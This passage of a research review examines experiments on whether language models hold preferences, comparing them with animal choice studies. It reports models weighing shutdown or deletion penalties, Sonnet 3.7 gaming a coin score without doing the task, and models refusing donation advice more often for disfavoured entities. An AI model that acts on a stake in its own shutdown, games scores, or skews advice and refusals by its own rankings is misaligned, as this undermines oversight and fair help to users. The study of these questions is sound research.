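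Models have also been inconsistent about outcomes that would affect them. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had eight models play a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. The models were told that choosing 3 would also bring a penalty, such as shutdown or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 would bring free time. A model that disliked shutdown should have given up the extra point once the penalty became severe enough. Of 48 combinations of model and outcome, 26 showed no detectable trade-off, and only five met the researchers' standard for coherent preferences.

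However, the instructions also told the models that their goal was to maximise points. A model that always chose 3 may have been following instructions, just as a person might ignore an imaginary penalty in a game. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the models have no preferences about shutdown.

### Letters, rooms and coins

An animal in a choice experiment usually gets what it chooses. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tried to set up the same arrangement for models. In separate conversations, they asked each of three versions of Anthropic's model Claude what it would like to talk about. They then let each model move around a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, such as consciousness. The other three rooms had coding problems, repetitive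 tasks, and criticism of the model. Each session began with a tour in which the model read the first 25 words of every letter.

In some sessions, the researchers introduced prices after the model had read four letters. The model had 200 coins, and entering the favourite room cost 20 coins while entering the room of criticism cost 2. In other sessions, the rooms paid coins instead, 2 for the favourite and 20 for criticism. Each entry in the table is the average share of letters that came from the favourite room over ten sessions.

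| Model | No prices | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

An even split would be 25 per cent. Without prices, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had named, so their choices matched their earlier statements. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference.

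The results with prices are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a share of about 25 per cent still suggests a strong preference when the favourite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest. But the coins had no stated use, and in every session with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins, so it could pay for its favourite room without giving anything up. The shares also include the first four letters, which the model read before the prices applied. When rooms paid coins, these early letters made up more than a third of all the letters that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read.

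Some models pursued the coins even though they were useless. Sonnet 3.7 averaged 1,150 coins per session, mostly by going in and out of the room of criticism without reading anything. This could be a preference for coins, or a habit of maximising any score that appears in the text.

Tagliabue and Dung also adapted a questionnaire on human wellbeing, with possible total scores from 42 to 294. Sonnet 3.7 averaged 210 normally and 253 when it first had to rate an unrelated conversation for publication. Opus 4's score rose from 178 to 204 when it had to put its answer in a block of computer code. These shifts were several times larger than the variation between repeated runs. The researchers say they are uncertain whether either experiment measured the models' welfare.

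### Offering a model what it prefers

A model might do better work when that work would bring about an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first gave the models paired choices between outcomes of four types: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving the lives of people of various nationalities, saving the lives of animals of various species, and political policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the rest.

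Much of that accuracy could come from the models mostly comparing numbers, like a capuchin that went to the fuller dish. In the first three types, each outcome gave a number of lives, and the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. The policies contained no such count, but the scale still predicted 92 per cent of the choices between them.

The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without knowing which outcome each was written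 for.

The researchers made 8,400 such comparisons. More than half were ties, which they excluded from the win rates. They also ran three other contrasts to check whether the models could vary the quality of their work and whether the judges would notice.

| Entry compared | Alternative | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a high-ranked outcome | Written for a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
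| Prompt asks for great effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Written for a harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the request for effort improved the work in 25. The request also lengthened the reports on technical failures by about 66 words, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between pairs of outcomes do not show that those outcomes can act as incentives.

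### Objections to the incentive test

A model might not believe that anyone will fund the outcome. The models wrote worse entries when the same kind of competition would fund something harmful, so they had noticed what the prize was. This is only partial evidence that they believed in it, because developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and a model could react to a harmful phrase without believing in the competition. A stronger test would first show the model that earlier prizes had been paid.

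Zhou and Ackerman found that entries written for preferred outcomes beat entries written under an ordinary prompt 48.6 per cent of the time, which does not differ significantly from an even split. The models had room to do better, since asking them for effort had produced entries that beat those from the ordinary prompt. Letting them reason before writing essays did not produce an effect either.

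The differences in utility might have been too small to matter. Zhou and Ackerman found that the preferred side did not reliably win more often when the gap was larger. But in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps, the preferred side won 57.3 per cent. If the comparisons were independent, at least one of the ten groups would be that far from an even split by chance only about one time in 25. The test would be worth repeating with only the outcomes at the very top and bottom of each ranking.

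The researchers also chose the harmful outcomes separately and did not place them on the models' utility scales. If these outcomes would have ranked far below all the others, a model's ranking may predict worse work at that extreme. The study would then show only that ordinary differences in utility don't affect quality.

Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost, and they accept that preferences could motivate other models or appear in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more consistent as models get larger, but this does not show that those preferences also motivate work more strongly.

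### Where stated preferences do predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five unnamed frontier models. They measured each model's preferences among 72 entities that people might donate to, then checked whether those preferences affected its behaviour in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Link with the model's preferences |
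|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities; correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Better for preferred entities in two models, unrelated in two, and a weak opposite trend in one |
| Completing longer tasks with software tools | No significant effect |

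Even in the two models that answered more questions correctly for preferred entities, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred. The test of longer tasks included only ten entities per model, so it could have missed a small effect.

The correlation with advice is limited evidence of preferences, since "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. Refusals are better evidence because the models weren't being asked to rank anything when they refused. Even so, a model might have learned from its training text to associate an entity with controversy, which could both lower the entity's ranking and make refusals more likely.

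Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Helpfulness training may outweigh a model's preferences when it works on a task for a user, or the preferences may be learned associations that produce consistent answers but have little effect on other behavior. The same explanations could apply to Zhou and Ackerman's result. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing versions of one model with different amounts of helpfulness training.

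In both studies, preferences had little effect on how well a model did an unrelated task. Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. The donation results are a reason for caution, because a model that ranks some groups above others could give biased advice to many users even if its essays were no worse.

### What the animals had that the models lack

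A rat drinks the root beer it chooses, but nothing happens to a model that chooses the parrot. The model has no hunger for the outcome to relieve and no experience to compare with what it expected. The best reply to this objection is that people also have preferences about things they will never experience, such as what happens after their deaths. Testing a model is also simpler in one way, because it consumes nothing and so does not get full between questions. But this means that models can't provide some of the strongest evidence that an animal's choices depend on what it wants, such as the monkeys valuing grape juice less after they had drunk a lot of it.

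A budget in a prompt only describes a limit unless the program enforces it. The rat's levers stopped working when it had used up its presses, but Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. This flaw in the design is avoidable. Tagliabue and Dung's sessions had a real limit of 10 or 20 minutes, and an experimenter could turn that limit into a budget by allowing a fixed number of actions and requiring more of them to enter one room than another.

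Experimenters usually tell a model what its options are, whereas most animals have to learn by trying them. This avoids the problem with the rats, which may not have noticed the difference between a 20 and a 25 per cent chance of food. But irrelevant changes in the wording of the options can change the model's answer. Models can also learn from earlier parts of a conversation, so an experimenter could leave the rooms unlabelled, skip the tour, and let the model find out what each room contains.

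Training on human writing is a more serious difference. People's writing is full of consistent choices, such as saving more lives rather than fewer, and a program that predicts what a person would say could reproduce them without valuing anything. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely, and they suggest that overlapping training text is the cause. Comparing choices with those of a random chooser, as animal experiments do, is therefore too weak a test for language models.

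Researchers can also deliberately train a model to have consistent preferences. Buchanan and Foster adjusted a small model, Llama 3.1 (8B), until its choices closely matched a level of risk aversion they had picked in advance. One could reply that a preference's origin does not determine whether it is real, since people also learn many of their preferences from others. But training gives us another explanation for the consistency, so we still have reason to want evidence beyond it.

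The animal experiments followed individuals for weeks or months, but Buchanan and Foster, like Mikaelson and colleagues, asked each question in a new session with no memory of the others. Tagliabue and Dung mention a philosophical view on which each conversation with a model produces a distinct individual. If so, a scale fitted to thousands of these answers describes a population, which may not choose as its members do. The best reply is that every conversation starts from the same trained network, so the procedure is more like testing one animal repeatedly and erasing its memory each time. This prevents preferences from drifting between tests, but it can't show whether they last. Repeating the same pairs of options throughout a long conversation would help test that.

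Finally, it takes a model no more work to answer "A" than "B", while mink had to push heavy doors to reach their pool. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows that models can produce better or worse work, so experimenters can measure something similar to effort. But we do not know whether writing a longer report is a burden to the model. Experimenters don't need to settle that question if they instead require the model to give up something else it regularly chooses in exchange for the option being tested.

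### Shaped by reward

Reward has shaped the behaviour of both pigeons and language models. A pigeon pecks a key more often after pecking has brought grain. Developers adjust a model to make it more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rated highly.

However, the pigeon was trained with grain and chooses between amounts of grain. The model chooses between, say, saving giraffes and saving pandas, but its training rewarded answers that people approved of. Its choices might therefore depend on which answer people would approve of rather than on the outcomes described, just as a pigeon's might depend on the brightness of a key rather than the size of the meal. The model's training also ended before the experiment began, so it could keep giving the same answers, as a rat can keep pressing a lever after the food has lost its value.

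### Controls that carry over

Several controls from the animal experiments can help test these possibilities. Researchers already commonly reverse the order of the options, much as the capuchins' traders swapped sides. Simulated random choosers are still useful, but researchers should add a benchmark for imitation. For example, they could ask the same model to predict what most people would choose. If those predictions matched the model's own choices as closely as its choices matched each other when the questions were repeated, we would not need to suppose that it had a ranking of its own.

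An experimenter can manipulate a model's state by changing the earlier conversation. Suppose a model usually enters the room of letters about consciousness. The experimenter could first give it 30 letters on that subject, or 30 on cooking as a control. If only the letters about consciousness made it choose another room, its preference would depend on what it had already read, as the monkeys' preferences depended on the juice they had already drunk. As in experiments on hunger in animals, the experimenter should predict the direction of the change before the test.

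An experimenter could also make the model use up a limited supply of actions to get what it prefers. If the model had only 12 actions and entering its favourite room took three, each visit would use a quarter of its supply. The experimenter could then increase the number of actions needed to enter, raise the total so that the model had just enough to repeat its old pattern of visits, and check for violations of WARP.

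Outcome devaluation would be the most informative control, provided that the model had to combine two facts. It would first learn by exploring that room 2 contains letters about consciousness. Later, in the hallway, it would read a message that all the letters about consciousness had been replaced with blank pages, with no mention of any room. In a control condition, it would read the same about the coding problems. A model that avoided room 2 only after reading about the letters would be choosing the room for what it expected to find there. If it kept going back to room 2, its earlier visits would be poor evidence that it preferred the letters.
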